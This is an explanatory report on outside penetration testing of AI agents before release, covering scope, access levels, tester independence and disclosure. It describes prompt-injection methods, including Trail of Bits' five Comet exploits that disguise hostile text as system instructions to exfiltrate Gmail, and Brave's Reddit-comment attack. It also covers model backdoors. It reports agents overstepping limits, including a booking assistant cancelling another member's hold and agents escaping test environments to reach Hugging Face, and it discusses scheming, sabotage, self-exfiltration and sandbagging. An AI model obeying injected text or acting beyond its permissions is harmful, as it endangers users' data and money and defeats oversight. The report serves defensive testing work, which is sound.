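# Penetration testing of AI agents by outside testers before release: access, scope and disclosure

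## What it means to penetration-test an agent before release

Penetration testing is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into a system, ending in a report of what the testers found. Companies have long bought such tests for their networks and websites. Some now also have outside specialists try to break an AI agent, hijack it or get it to do harm before it is released. The methods come largely from software security, but agents differ enough from ordinary programs that the usual terms of a test need to change.

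### Agent, model and harness

Here, an agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as browsing, running code or sending email. In the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) from the US standards agency NIST, the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) described agent systems as able to take autonomous actions that affect real-world systems. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, acknowledged in its response that the word "agent" has no settled definition.

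All sections use the example of a software company that builds an office assistant, which reads a user's mail, browses the web and can make payments. The company rents the assistant's language model from a frontier laboratory, one of the few firms that train the most capable models. In this report, the developer is whoever submits the agent for testing, so the software company is the developer even though it rents the model. The tester is the outside person or body that examines the agent.

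The model only takes in and produces text. The rest of the agent is the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits. When a user types "pay this month's invoices", the harness sends the model that request with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with a call to search the inbox. The harness runs the search and returns the emails to the model as more text. The model then outputs a payment request, which the harness either carries out or blocks. This loop continues until the job is done.

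A flaw can be on either side of that division. A rule that the assistant must never pay anyone outside an approved list of suppliers might exist only in the model's instructions, or the payment code might enforce it whatever the model outputs. ZwillGen, a firm that tests agents for clients, reports in *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026) that it keeps finding limits that exist only as written instructions, which an agent can reinterpret or get around, and tools with more power than the product needs. A test of the rented model alone would miss these problems. ZwillGen sells agent tests and gives no counts, so its account shows that the problems occur but not how common they are.

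### An ordinary penetration test, step by step

Two documents set out the norm for testing ordinary software. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), which security staff usually call NIST SP 800-115, divides a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. *The Penetration Testing Execution Standard* (PTES), which draws on working testers' experience, divides much the same work into seven parts: pre-engagement interactions, intelligence gathering, threat modelling, vulnerability analysis, exploitation, post-exploitation and reporting. The target might be, for example, a website where suppliers upload their invoices.

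The parties first agree on the scope, which is what the testers may attack. Under PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, the customer supplies network addresses and domain names, and the testers confirm that the customer owns them, since a machine could belong to someone else, such as a hospital. The parties separately write rules of engagement, which state what methods the testers may use, at what hours they may work, and when they must stop.

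The customer then signs a Permission to Test, which authorises testing of its own systems only. No testing starts before the customer signs. If another company hosts the invoice site, PTES also requires that company's permission, because a customer cannot consent on behalf of its suppliers.

Actual testing begins with reconnaissance, which Scarfone and colleagues call discovery. The testers collect host names, staff names and software versions, then compare these details with databases of known flaws and with their own experience to identify possible flaws, which are still unconfirmed.

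Testers then try to exploit each suspected flaw to confirm or refute it. A successful exploit often gives them only limited access, which they use to look for the next weakness. On the invoice site, a guessed password might get them into an ordinary supplier account, and a badly configured server behind it might then expose the payment records. These attacks can damage the systems being tested, so Scarfone and colleagues advise testers to log every command. They also recommend that testers leave the affected systems alone if a genuine incident occurs during the test.

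The final report describes each flaw, rates its risk and explains how to reduce it. Urgent findings go out sooner: testers who gain administrator rights on a critical system tell the customer's named contact immediately. Penetration testers also have settled rules about whom to tell of a flaw and when. Nicholas Carlini, a Google DeepMind researcher who began as a penetration tester, said at a workshop in October 2024 that he knew of no such rules for AI, according to Freedom to Tinker, a blog on technology policy. If a flaw lay in a model that many companies rent, it was unclear which of them he should warn. (A later section covers disclosure deadlines.)

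Finally, the customer repairs the flaws and the testers try again. According to Scarfone and colleagues, a retest verifies a repair only if it mirrors the original test. PTES recommends a contract term requiring any retest to take place within a set time after the final report, because otherwise the engagement can drag on unpaid.

### Audits, bug bounties and red teaming

An audit checks an organisation's practices against stated criteria, often through documents and checklists. It may find that the office assistant's developer has a policy on payment limits, whereas a penetration tester would try to get a payment past the limit. Audits and penetration tests can overlap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of leading AI companies, recommends active attack as a core part of security audits.

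A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay people who find flaws, with larger payments for more serious ones. It draws on a broad pool of researchers and has no fixed end, so *Frontier AI Auditing* treats it as a continuous complement to formal tests. However, it does not give the developer a named team that has agreed to cover a particular scope by a particular date.

Red teaming is harder to define because two professions use the term differently. In cybersecurity, a red team imitates a realistic adversary. In AI, the term came to mean a wider search for any harmful behaviour, not only security flaws, which is how it is used here. That meaning is changing as models gain tools. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that red teams for agents look for a harmful action, which may emerge only after several turns and tool calls, rather than the harmful text that red teams for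 language models look for.

AI red teams and cybersecurity red teams have worked largely apart. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cybersecurity red teams. None of the cybersecurity papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, when scope and rules of engagement should be set. Commercial testers seldom publish, so actual practice may be less divided. But a developer hiring testers for the office assistant has reason to ask whether a team can do both kinds of testing.

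### Hijacking, misuse and the agent's own choices

Testers can check whether an outsider can turn the office assistant against its user. Suppose a stranger sends the user an email that looks like an invoice but contains text meant for the assistant. If the assistant obeys and pays the stranger, the attack has succeeded without a stolen password or a breached server. This is called prompt injection, in which text placed in material the agent reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. CAISI calls such attacks "hijacking", according to FedScoop. Testers describe them with three terms defined in *GreyZone* (2026), a paper on automated attack services. The attack objective is the violation the tester wants to cause (here, a payment to the stranger), the attack surface is the way in (the inbox), and the payload is the hostile text.

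Security specialists have an older name for this pattern, the confused deputy, in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing its legitimate authority. Here, the stranger, who isn't allowed to make payments, gets the assistant to use its own permission to make one.

The other question is what harm the assistant can do with no outsider involved. The user may be malicious, such as an employee who tells it to pay a fake supplier or break into a competitor's website. Harm may also occur when nobody intends it. ZwillGen recounts a news story from Australia in which a gym member asked an AI assistant to book a class. Without being told to, the assistant tried out a cancellation function on another member, cancelled that person's hold and moved its own user up the waiting list. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *NIST CAISI Issues Request for Information on Securing AI Agent Systems*, CAISI's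 request also covers harm without malicious input, for instance through specification gaming, where a system meets the literal terms of a goal in a way its author didn't want.

These questions need different tests. To study hijacking, the tester plants hostile content but keeps the user's request harmless, while to study misuse, the tester plays a hostile user. To study the agent's own choices, ZwillGen sets a goal, blocks part of the obvious route and watches whether the agent asks for help, stops, or treats the barrier as a technical problem to solve.

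The wording of a contract can leave out one of these cases. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf, 2026) defines penetration as getting an AI system to behave in a way that violates its operational purpose, by a path an adversary could feasibly take. This definition counts the hostile invoice as a break-in even though every server remains intact, and it keeps testers from reporting every model error as a security flaw. But it excludes the gym booking, which involved no adversary. A developer who ordered a test on those terms could receive a clean report on an assistant that cancels strangers' bookings.

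Sinha and colleagues compare an agent that acts against its developer's intentions to an insider threat. In September 2025 they judged that such agents appeared to pose very little risk or misbehaved only in artificial scenarios. This was before the 2026 cases in which agents escaped their test environments and reached the systems of outside companies.

### Where agents differ from ordinary software

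Much of the office assistant is ordinary software, which can have ordinary flaws. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) gives weak authentication as an example of a risk that agents share with other programs. Sinha and colleagues conclude from this overlap that testing AI should develop as a branch of cybersecurity. They also set out the opposing view, that AI systems differ in kind and need their own bounty programmes and disclosure centres, and that borrowed rules would impose the wrong structure on a young field. They answer that attackers take the easiest way in, whether or not it involves the model. This is a convincing argument about whom to hire, since a team that only writes prompts would miss an unprotected payment interface. But the ordinary procedure still has to change in three places.

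The same attack on an agent succeeds only some of the time, because a model's output usually involves chance and also shifts with small changes in the text before it. The hostile invoice might fail nineteen times and work on the twentieth. Conventional exploits usually give more consistent results, although some, such as those that depend on exact timing, are unreliable too. Testers of agents therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its stated goal. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want the conditions recorded with it, including the model version, the wording of the prompt and the contents of memory. They add that even a moderate rate can matter where the consequence is severe. The section on turning test runs into findings covers how many attempts are enough. Chance also makes a retest less conclusive, because the original attack could fail once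 after a repair even if the repair did not work.

Anything the agent reads can carry an attack. Ordinary software has a related weakness, since a website that passes a visitor's text straight into a database query may run that text as a command, but programmers know how to keep data and commands apart. In an agent, the developer's instructions, the user's request, emails and web pages all reach the model as language in one shared context. Allahbakhsh and colleagues note that researchers have built ways to rank trusted instructions above untrusted data or to separate them, but consider the separation fragile and hard to validate over many steps. A list of network addresses is therefore no longer enough to define the scope of a test. The office assistant's attack surface includes every email a stranger can send it, every page it might open, attachments, stored memories and the descriptions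 of its own tools.

An agent under test can itself act on third parties. Ordinary tests can also hit the wrong target, which is why PTES has testers confirm ownership before they begin, but in those tests the testers choose the targets. An agent chooses some of its own steps, so a tester who gives the office assistant a harmless goal may see it write to a real supplier or probe a website that nobody agreed to include. Testers can read the rules of engagement and be held to them. Putting the same rules in the agent's instructions gives no comparable assurance. An agent may treat them as advice, as ZwillGen found with payment-style limits, so the boundary has to be built into the test environment.

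### What "before release" can mean

Release has several stages, and a test can come before any of them. The earliest is internal use, when the developer's own staff start using the office assistant. Once the assistant reads a real inbox, any stranger who can write to that inbox can attack it, even though the developer might regard this stage as practice. If the assistant can also pay real invoices, the developer is exposed to serious risk well before the first customer uses it.

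The next stage is a limited trial with a few invited customers. Their mail and money are at risk, but the developer can still watch each account closely and withdraw the product quickly. Public launch removes most of that control, because attackers can then get the assistant and practise attacking it.

An early test leaves time for repairs, but the product may change a great deal afterwards, while a late test examines something close to what customers will get but may come after the launch date is fixed. Scarfone and colleagues described the same time pressure in ordinary software, where assessments often come with little notice and a narrow window. They also warned that differences between a test copy and the live system can hide flaws. With an agent there are more of these differences, because the laboratory may update the rented model, or the developer may add a tool or rewrite the standing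 instructions, and the earlier success rates may no longer hold. A report on the office assistant therefore needs to name the versions of the model and harness that the testers attacked, and the release stage the test was meant to inform.

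## Who can test an unreleased agent, and how a company submits one

The company building the office assistant can look for testers among government institutes, non-profit evaluators, commercial security firms, and invited groups of independent researchers. In practice, only commercial firms and invited researchers are available to a company of its size.

| Route | Who can use it | Who pays | Usual contract | What comes back |
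|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Frontier developers | The institute; no fee announced | Voluntary memorandum | Private feedback, sometimes joint research |
| Non-profit evaluators | Mostly frontier developers | Donors, sometimes the developer | Individually negotiated, usually confidential | An assessment, often with a public summary |
| Commercial security firms | Any company with the money | The developer | Ordinary services contract with a written scope | A report that rates each flaw |
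| Invited researchers | Any company that can fund rewards and check reports | The developer, for each accepted flaw | Programme rules that each researcher accepts | Separate reports of single flaws |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies, sorts third-party assessments by purpose. In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's own testing, for example by re-running its key tests or asking whether a test measures what the developer claims. In robustness assessments, they use their own methods, including attacks on safeguards, so a penetration test belongs here. In supplementation, they add expertise or staff to the developer's team. Bringing in outside experts to help run a company's own tests does not check its conclusions, though developers can easily present it as if it did. The Forum describes what its member firms do or are considering, and says no agreed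 standard exists yet.

### Government institutes

NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after public release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and evaluators from across government can take part, if necessary in classified settings. CAISI's partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024 and continue under updated memoranda, a spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

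A memorandum of understanding records what the parties intend to do, and is usually much looser than a contract for services. Britain uses this instrument too. *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (DSIT, 2025) sets out the "shared intent" of the company and DSIT, the government department that houses the AI Security Institute (AISI). Google DeepMind (2025) said it would share models, data and ideas with AISI and publish joint reports. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes AISI's voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, in which its specialists look for vulnerabilities in the companies' systems and help to strengthen the safeguards. Microsoft agreed in 2026 to submit models to both institutes, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

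The company building the office assistant cannot use this route. Every agreement above is with a company that trains frontier models, and CAISI concentrates on national security. NIST describes CAISI as industry's main contact in the US government for testing commercial AI systems, so a small company could write to it, but NIST announced no testing service it could apply for.

The company may still benefit indirectly if one of the institutes has tested the model it rents, though that test would not cover the assistant's harness. CAISI has examined at least one finished agent, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent (see the next section), but a frontier laboratory submitted that one too.

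### Non-profit evaluators

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of the most advanced agents. It has partnered with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Donors fund it, and it takes no money from AI companies, although it uses a significant amount of free model access from them. In September 2026, METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

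Apollo Research tests mainly for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. People often group it with the non-profits, but Apollo Research announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. A third evaluator, Transluce, was among four organisations, with METR, Apollo and Goodfire, that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026 to work inside the company, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. (A later section covers the terms.)

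The public usually gets a short summary of such an assessment. For example, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* has an entry for Muse Spark, a Meta model that Apollo tested for behaviours including sabotage, attempts to copy itself out of its developer's control, and deliberate underperformance. Apollo found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had yet observed, meaning that the model often recognised it was being tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that, as of December 2025, evaluators typically worked under custom, confidential contracts, and developers sometimes did not name their evaluators.

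A small company has little chance here either. There are few such evaluators, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that people with both testing skill and specialist knowledge are scarce. The evaluators also face high costs. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one evaluator explained that responsibly testing whether a model can exploit serious unpublished flaws would require buying information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. An evaluator looking for loss of control may also never check whether a stranger's email can trigger a payment, which is what the office assistant's developer most needs to know.

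### Commercial firms and invited researchers

Any company that can afford it can hire a commercial security firm to test an unreleased agent. Like the contract for an ordinary penetration test, the contract lists targets, exclusions, credentials and stop conditions. The firm gives the customer a written report of its findings and their severity. Trail of Bits, an American security firm, includes such a report in every engagement.

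*AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in SC Media, proposes adding such a right to testing contracts. If a testing firm discovers three months after a job that it had misconfigured its test environment, the customer would want to know whether its own runs used the faulty configuration, but an ordinary contract may not entitle it to an answer. In one such case, Irregular, a firm that tests models for frontier laboratories, traced incidents that several customers had disclosed to the same underlying problem in one test scenario. A clause requiring the tester to record each run's configuration would take little effort and seems well worth including.

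The other realistic choice is to invite researchers. A public bug bounty would reveal the product, so before release a developer has to run a private one, admitting selected people under confidentiality terms. The developer pays only for flaws it accepts, so the cost depends on results, but the total is hard to predict. Its staff must also reproduce every report, which is slow when an attack succeeds only some of the time. Because the researchers don't promise to test the whole agent either, a small company will usually do better to hire a firm first and invite researchers once it has fixed the obvious flaws.

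### One commercial test from start to finish

Perplexity, an AI search company, hired Trail of Bits to test the AI features of its Comet browser before launch. An assistant in Comet's sidebar can read the current page, search the browsing history and operate the browser. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) dates the audit to April 2025, about three months before the July 2025 launch reported in BforeAI's *Malicious Activity Surrounding Perplexity's Comet Browser Launch* (2025).

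The testers began with a threat model, an analysis of who might attack the product and how. They treated the user's computer, which holds cookies and browsing data, as one zone and Perplexity's servers, which host Comet's chat and agent sessions, as another. They then worked out how each of the assistant's tools could move data between the two. An attacker who controlled those tools could take private data from any website where the user was logged in.

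The testers used this to choose a concrete objective, which was to send a user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server when the user asked for a summary of a page the attacker controlled. Trail of Bits wrote five exploits, and all five succeeded. They used four techniques, often in combination, which disguised the hostile text as instructions for summarising the page, a security check, system instructions or a request from the user. One exploit contained accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected them, the assistant identified the message as fraudulent and the attack stopped working. The developer therefore needs the exact text of each attack, including any typing errors, for a retest.

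Trail of Bits also made recommendations for any team building such a product, including giving the agent only the permissions it needs and treating system instructions, user input and outside content as separate levels of trust. Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, credited the firm with helping to find and close the gaps before launch. The public account appeared in February 2026, ten months after the audit, and doesn't include the price, contract terms or success rates.

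Despite the test, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported a flaw of the same kind to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Chaikin and Sahib showed in *Agentic Browser Security* that instructions hidden in a Reddit comment could let an attacker take over a user's Perplexity account once the user asked Comet to summarise the page. Perplexity's first fix was incomplete, and Brave found after publishing in August that the problem persisted. Perplexity's security team wrote that October that prompt injection "remains an unsolved problem across the industry", as quoted in PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*.

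The product may have changed in the three months between the April test and launch, so Brave's finding does not show that the test was poor. But Brave's attack relied on the weakness Trail of Bits had warned about, which is that the assistant can mistake text on a page for instructions. A company that pays for such a test should expect to learn about specific vulnerabilities, and should not tell customers that prompt injection is no longer possible.

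### What the developer hands over

Testers work faster if they don't have to reconstruct the product from outside. For the office assistant, the developer would hand over:

- a description of the architecture, showing where the model runs, which servers the harness uses and where outside text gets in;
- a list of every tool, with the description the model receives and the data the tool can read or change;
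- the permissions behind each tool, and whether code or only the model's instructions enforce them;
- a threat model that names the likely attackers and the outcomes the company fears most;
- test accounts, including a mailbox of invented mail, a payment account that cannot move real money, and a second customer's account for checking whether one customer can reach another's data;
- a build identifier for the exact version under test;
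- a named contact who can answer questions during testing hours and has the authority to stop the test.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests adding documentation of known vulnerabilities, so that testers don't spend paid days finding them again. It also suggests adding a clear statement of what the product may and may not do. Without that statement, the developer and the testers may later disagree about whether a finding is a flaw.

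The build identifier should cover the company's own code, the model version, the standing instructions and the tool settings. It should also record the agent's budget and safeguards, which OpenAI says affect performance. If the laboratory can update the rented model without changing its name, the company should ask for a fixed version for the length of the test.

This package would be valuable to a thief, so the company should also ask how the tester will protect it. Attackers have targeted at least one tester, METR, which disclosed in August 2026 that they had stolen a key to public models earlier that year and had later probed its infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

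### A calendar counted back from release

Some outside reviewers of frontier models have had more than 20 working days before release, while others have had less than a week or no time at all. When the window is short, testers find less and the developer has no time to fix what they do find. The calendar below is an example for the office assistant, and a larger or riskier product would need more time.

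| Weeks before release | Work |
|---|---|
| 12–11 | Choose the tester, sign the contract, and get permission from the laboratory and any hosting company |
| 10 | Hand over the package and check together that the test accounts work |
| 9–7 | Test, with serious findings reported the same day |
| 6 | Deliver the report and go through each finding with the engineers |
| 5–3 | Repair |
| 2 | Retest the repaired build |
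| 1 | Decide whether to release, with the model, harness and tools frozen |

Repair gets as much time as testing because some findings will need more than a new sentence in the model's instructions. If the payment tool has to enforce the list of approved suppliers, engineers must write that code and check that it doesn't block legitimate payments. The company also has to be willing to delay the release if the retest fails.

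"Release" in this calendar should mean the day the assistant first reads real mail, even if only the company's own staff are using it.

### Whether a test of the finished version comes too late

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that, for laboratories that train models, a test of the finished version comes too late to catch scheming. A scheming model would escape detection at the final checkpoint, the saved version that the developer intends to release, only if two conditions held. It would have to misbehave only when its developers lacked effective oversight, and its reasoning would have to be too obscure for testers to predict how it would act in other situations.

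A tendency to game the training process might surface halfway through training and then disappear from view, even though the goal behind it remained. The final checkpoint would then look clean, but testers with access to intermediate checkpoints might catch the tendency while it was visible. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to test those checkpoints, inspect the training data and review how the developer responded to warning signs. The review matters because a developer who repeatedly trains away alarming reasoning may improve only how the model's reasoning reads.

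Apollo also argues that testing the final checkpoint delays the release for as long as the test lasts, while an assessment during training can run alongside development.

Harm can also begin before release. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, told Axios that external deployment is "just no longer the important barrier for harm". In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Apollo contends that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

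The Hugging Face case is good evidence that unreleased agents can damage other companies, but much weaker evidence that models hide their goals during training. Apollo Research says it is "very uncertain" whether scheming is easier to detect during training. It also acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge in the wild, so it is unclear how to test for one. Apollo plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it stands to benefit from demand for them.

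A late test is still necessary. The Comet exploits worked because the assistant could open web pages in a browser where the user was logged in to Gmail, and testing a model halfway through training could not have revealed that combination. The Frontier Model Forum finds open-ended assessments most valuable on representative models that are close to deployment or already deployed, because testers may otherwise report artefacts of development. Apollo itself tested a representative final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alongside earlier ones.

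The office assistant's developer rents its model, so it has no training run to open to outside testers. It can still have the assistant tested at more than one point in time, since a single test is not enough. The AI Security Institute recommends testing again after significant changes to a system, such as a new tool, fine-tuning or a longer context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once), and when outside developments give users new capabilities.

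### Who selects and pays the tester

In an ordinary penetration test, the company whose product is tested chooses and pays the tester and decides who sees the report. This causes little trouble when only the company reads the report, because a company that wants to fix its product gains nothing from a test that misses flaws. But when the company shows the report to buyers, insurers or regulators, a clean report may be worth more to it than an accurate one, and a tester who wants to be hired again has a reason to report fewer flaws.

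*Frontier AI Auditing* uses Enron and Wirecard, two corporate frauds that financial auditors failed to stop, to warn about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Evaluators of frontier models are in a similar position, since only a handful of companies train such models. They also depend on those companies for access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and companies, with no uniform rules to correct it.

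A tester can become dependent on a developer without taking its money. Developers give METR free tokens, the units in which they meter use of a model, and METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Tokens for the test itself are hard to object to, because a tester has to run the model. Tokens for a tester's other work are closer to a fee, because the developer could withdraw them after an unwelcome finding. METR discloses the arrangement and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, which limits the problem without removing it. A contract could reduce the problem further by fixing the number of tokens in advance and barring the developer from cutting it in response to results.

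Other business between the parties raises the same concern. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, a tester who works inside the developer, and will fund the work directly. The two companies already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess. That seems right for any assessment meant to reassure the public. Even if Accenture reports honestly, outsiders may doubt it because they cannot see how much the rest of the relationship influenced its judgement.

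*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A small company cannot build such a system, but it can pay testers the same fee whatever they find, and tell the report's recipients who paid for it and what the scope left out.

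### Accrediting testers and grading audits

Buyers of ordinary penetration tests can look for accreditation from CREST, an international non-profit. CREST accredits security companies after reviewing how they work, and certifies individual testers through examinations. Its accreditation gives buyers some assurance about who will do the test, but not about how deeply a particular test went. A credential earned on networks and websites also doesn't prove that a tester is skilled at hijacking agents.

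The four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* grade the audit instead. An audit ranks higher the less it relies on the company's word. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. An early example is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The paper recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At this level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on company statements and look at the whole organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

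The two schemes therefore measure different things. An accredited firm might spend a week attacking a product from outside, while an unaccredited specialist might have free access to the developer's systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for both kinds of assurance and proposes an accreditation programme for AI auditors, with tiered certificates and a separate supervisory body. The Frontier Model Forum also says accreditation in this field is at an early stage.

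The levels apply to frontier companies, so the office assistant's developer cannot ask for a level 2 audit. The developer can ask the testers to list in their report every fact they accepted from the company without checking, such as a claim that the payment code enforces the supplier list. The best evidence of a tester's skill with agents is probably a sample report from earlier work on a product with similar tools.

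### What laws and pledges ask for

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR reported that they pledged, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The pledge is voluntary, and its wording does not require a penetration test. A company could satisfy it by having an auditor review documents and interview staff, without attacking an agent.

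Illinois SB 315 also calls for outside assessment. A duty to have an audit or assessment does not by itself require a developer to let outsiders attack its agent, so a company covered by such a law should check whether it specifies adversarial testing. The office assistant's developer is not a party to the Accord and is more likely to face a demand for a penetration test from a large customer, who can require one in the purchase contract and ask to see the results.

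## What access testers get, and what each level lets them find

The handover package for the office assistant gives testers more than a stranger would have, but whether it is enough depends on which flaws they are looking for. Access has several parts, which a developer can grant separately, so a contract that promises "full access" is vague unless it lists which parts are included.

### What each part of access adds

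Without the access described in each case below, testers could not look for the flaw, although they might still run into it by luck.

Testers can find some flaws only by using the agent as users do. Suppose the office assistant's approval screen shows the supplier's name but cuts off the account number. Even if the model behaves correctly and the payment code requires approval, a user could approve a payment to a stranger who has copied a supplier's name. Testers who only send text straight to the model would miss this flaw because they never see the screen.

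Testers who can read the agent's instructions, tool definitions and source code can see which rules the software enforces. For example, the payment code might skip the approved-supplier check for any payment marked as a refund. A tester reading the code would see the gap, but a tester without the code could send hundreds of hostile invoices and never try a refund.

Logs record what the harness did, and the chain of thought is the text in which a model reasons before it answers. If the assistant receives a hostile invoice and doesn't pay it, the attack appears to have failed. But the chain of thought may show that the assistant accepted the attacker's instruction and stopped only because the account didn't have enough money. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that reading the chain of thought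 helps evaluators tell a model that refuses a task from one that can't do it.

Testing a model with its safeguards off shows how much depends on a single layer of protection. For example, a filter that removes suspicious emails before the model reads them might block every attack in a test. With the filter off, the testers might find that the model obeys nearly all the same attacks. That would mean only the filter was protecting the customers' money, and an attacker would need just one phrasing that it misses.

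Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples the tester chooses. Access to internals means seeing the numbers inside the model, either its permanent weights or the activations it produces while it works. The rented model might contain a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a trigger. For example, it might pay any invoice containing one odd phrase that testers are unlikely to type. Charnock and colleagues consider backdoors very hard to detect from outside, even for evaluators who have the full training data.

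Internal documents show testers what the company intended. For example, its policy might require two people to approve any payment above $5,000, while the assistant asks for only one approval. A tester who hasn't seen the policy would assume that was the intended design.

Working time matters as much as any of these. A hostile email could plant a false account number in the assistant's memory, where it does nothing until the monthly invoices fall due. To find that weakness, a tester has to learn how the memory works, build an attack around it and run it more than once. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new methods or re-run failed tests. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had no more than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

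A short test can still be useful. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, VentureBeat reported. It also noticed that the product relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, and that this monitoring could become a single point of failure. These results don't show how many more flaws FAR.AI would have found in another 40 hours.

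### Access Levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues group access to the model, information about it and working time into three Access Levels, each of which includes everything in the one before. They designed the levels for testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, not for testing whether a stranger can hijack an office assistant.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time allowed |
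|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Queries and outputs; checkpoints; a version without training to refuse; chain of thought; ability to switch safety filters on and off | System prompt (the standing instructions); the model's tools and permissions; outline of training topics; statements about internal tests; safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Adds unfiltered fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, the probability of each word, and the filters' responses | Adds non-public tool and data settings and a detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
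| AL3, "white-box" | Adds full access to activations and other internals, fine-tuning towards any goal the tester sets, and direct access to the filters | Adds a breakdown of training data, the design of the harness, full internal test reports, filter thresholds and staff access rules | More than 20 business days |

The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models and AL2 for models with significantly greater capabilities. AL3 might suit a model whose release depends on the result.

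The time column is unclear. Charnock and colleagues set the same minimum of 20 business days for AL1 and AL2, but they describe AL1 evaluators as having too little time to re-run tests or design their own, while AL2 evaluators are supposed to have time for both. A developer who adopts the levels should therefore specify the number of days separately.

The labels can also mislead. Most penetration testers would not call a test black-box if they had the system prompt and a version of the system with its protections removed. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses the same three labels differently, placing system prompts and the raw chain of thought at AL2. A contract that promises only "AL1 access" therefore leaves unclear whether the tester can read the system prompt, so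 it needs to name each item.

One part of access can't replace another, but it can make another more useful. Evaluators with only a few days won't get through a large set of internal reports. If they can see the probability the model assigns to each word, they may need fewer runs to estimate how often it will behave in a given way.

In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues considered AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. They found no case of a company giving outside evaluators white-box access to a closed model, one whose weights it keeps private. But they relied on public information, and companies may grant more access in private. Embedded evaluators (covered in a later section) may also see more.

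### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

Charnock and colleagues link their levels to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary way for providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. In their reading, "appropriate" access can mean best practice (AL1), the state of the art (AL2) or something more innovative (AL3).

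Charnock and colleagues classify levels of access mainly by what companies already do. Several developers let outsiders query models before release, so black-box access counts as best practice. Some have at times allowed fine-tuning or shown word probabilities, so those count as the state of the art. White-box access to closed models would go further than any developer has gone. Charnock and colleagues warn that the Code leaves room for disagreement and that following best practice may not be enough to comply with it.

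Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires "adequate access" for evaluation teams but does not divide access into levels. Its single list of examples, all qualified by "as appropriate", includes activations, gradients (which show how a change inside the model would affect its output), the chain of thought and the model version with the fewest safety mitigations. An evaluator who needs gradients for a particular test could therefore argue that the Code provides for them, even though Charnock and colleagues put them at the top level of access.

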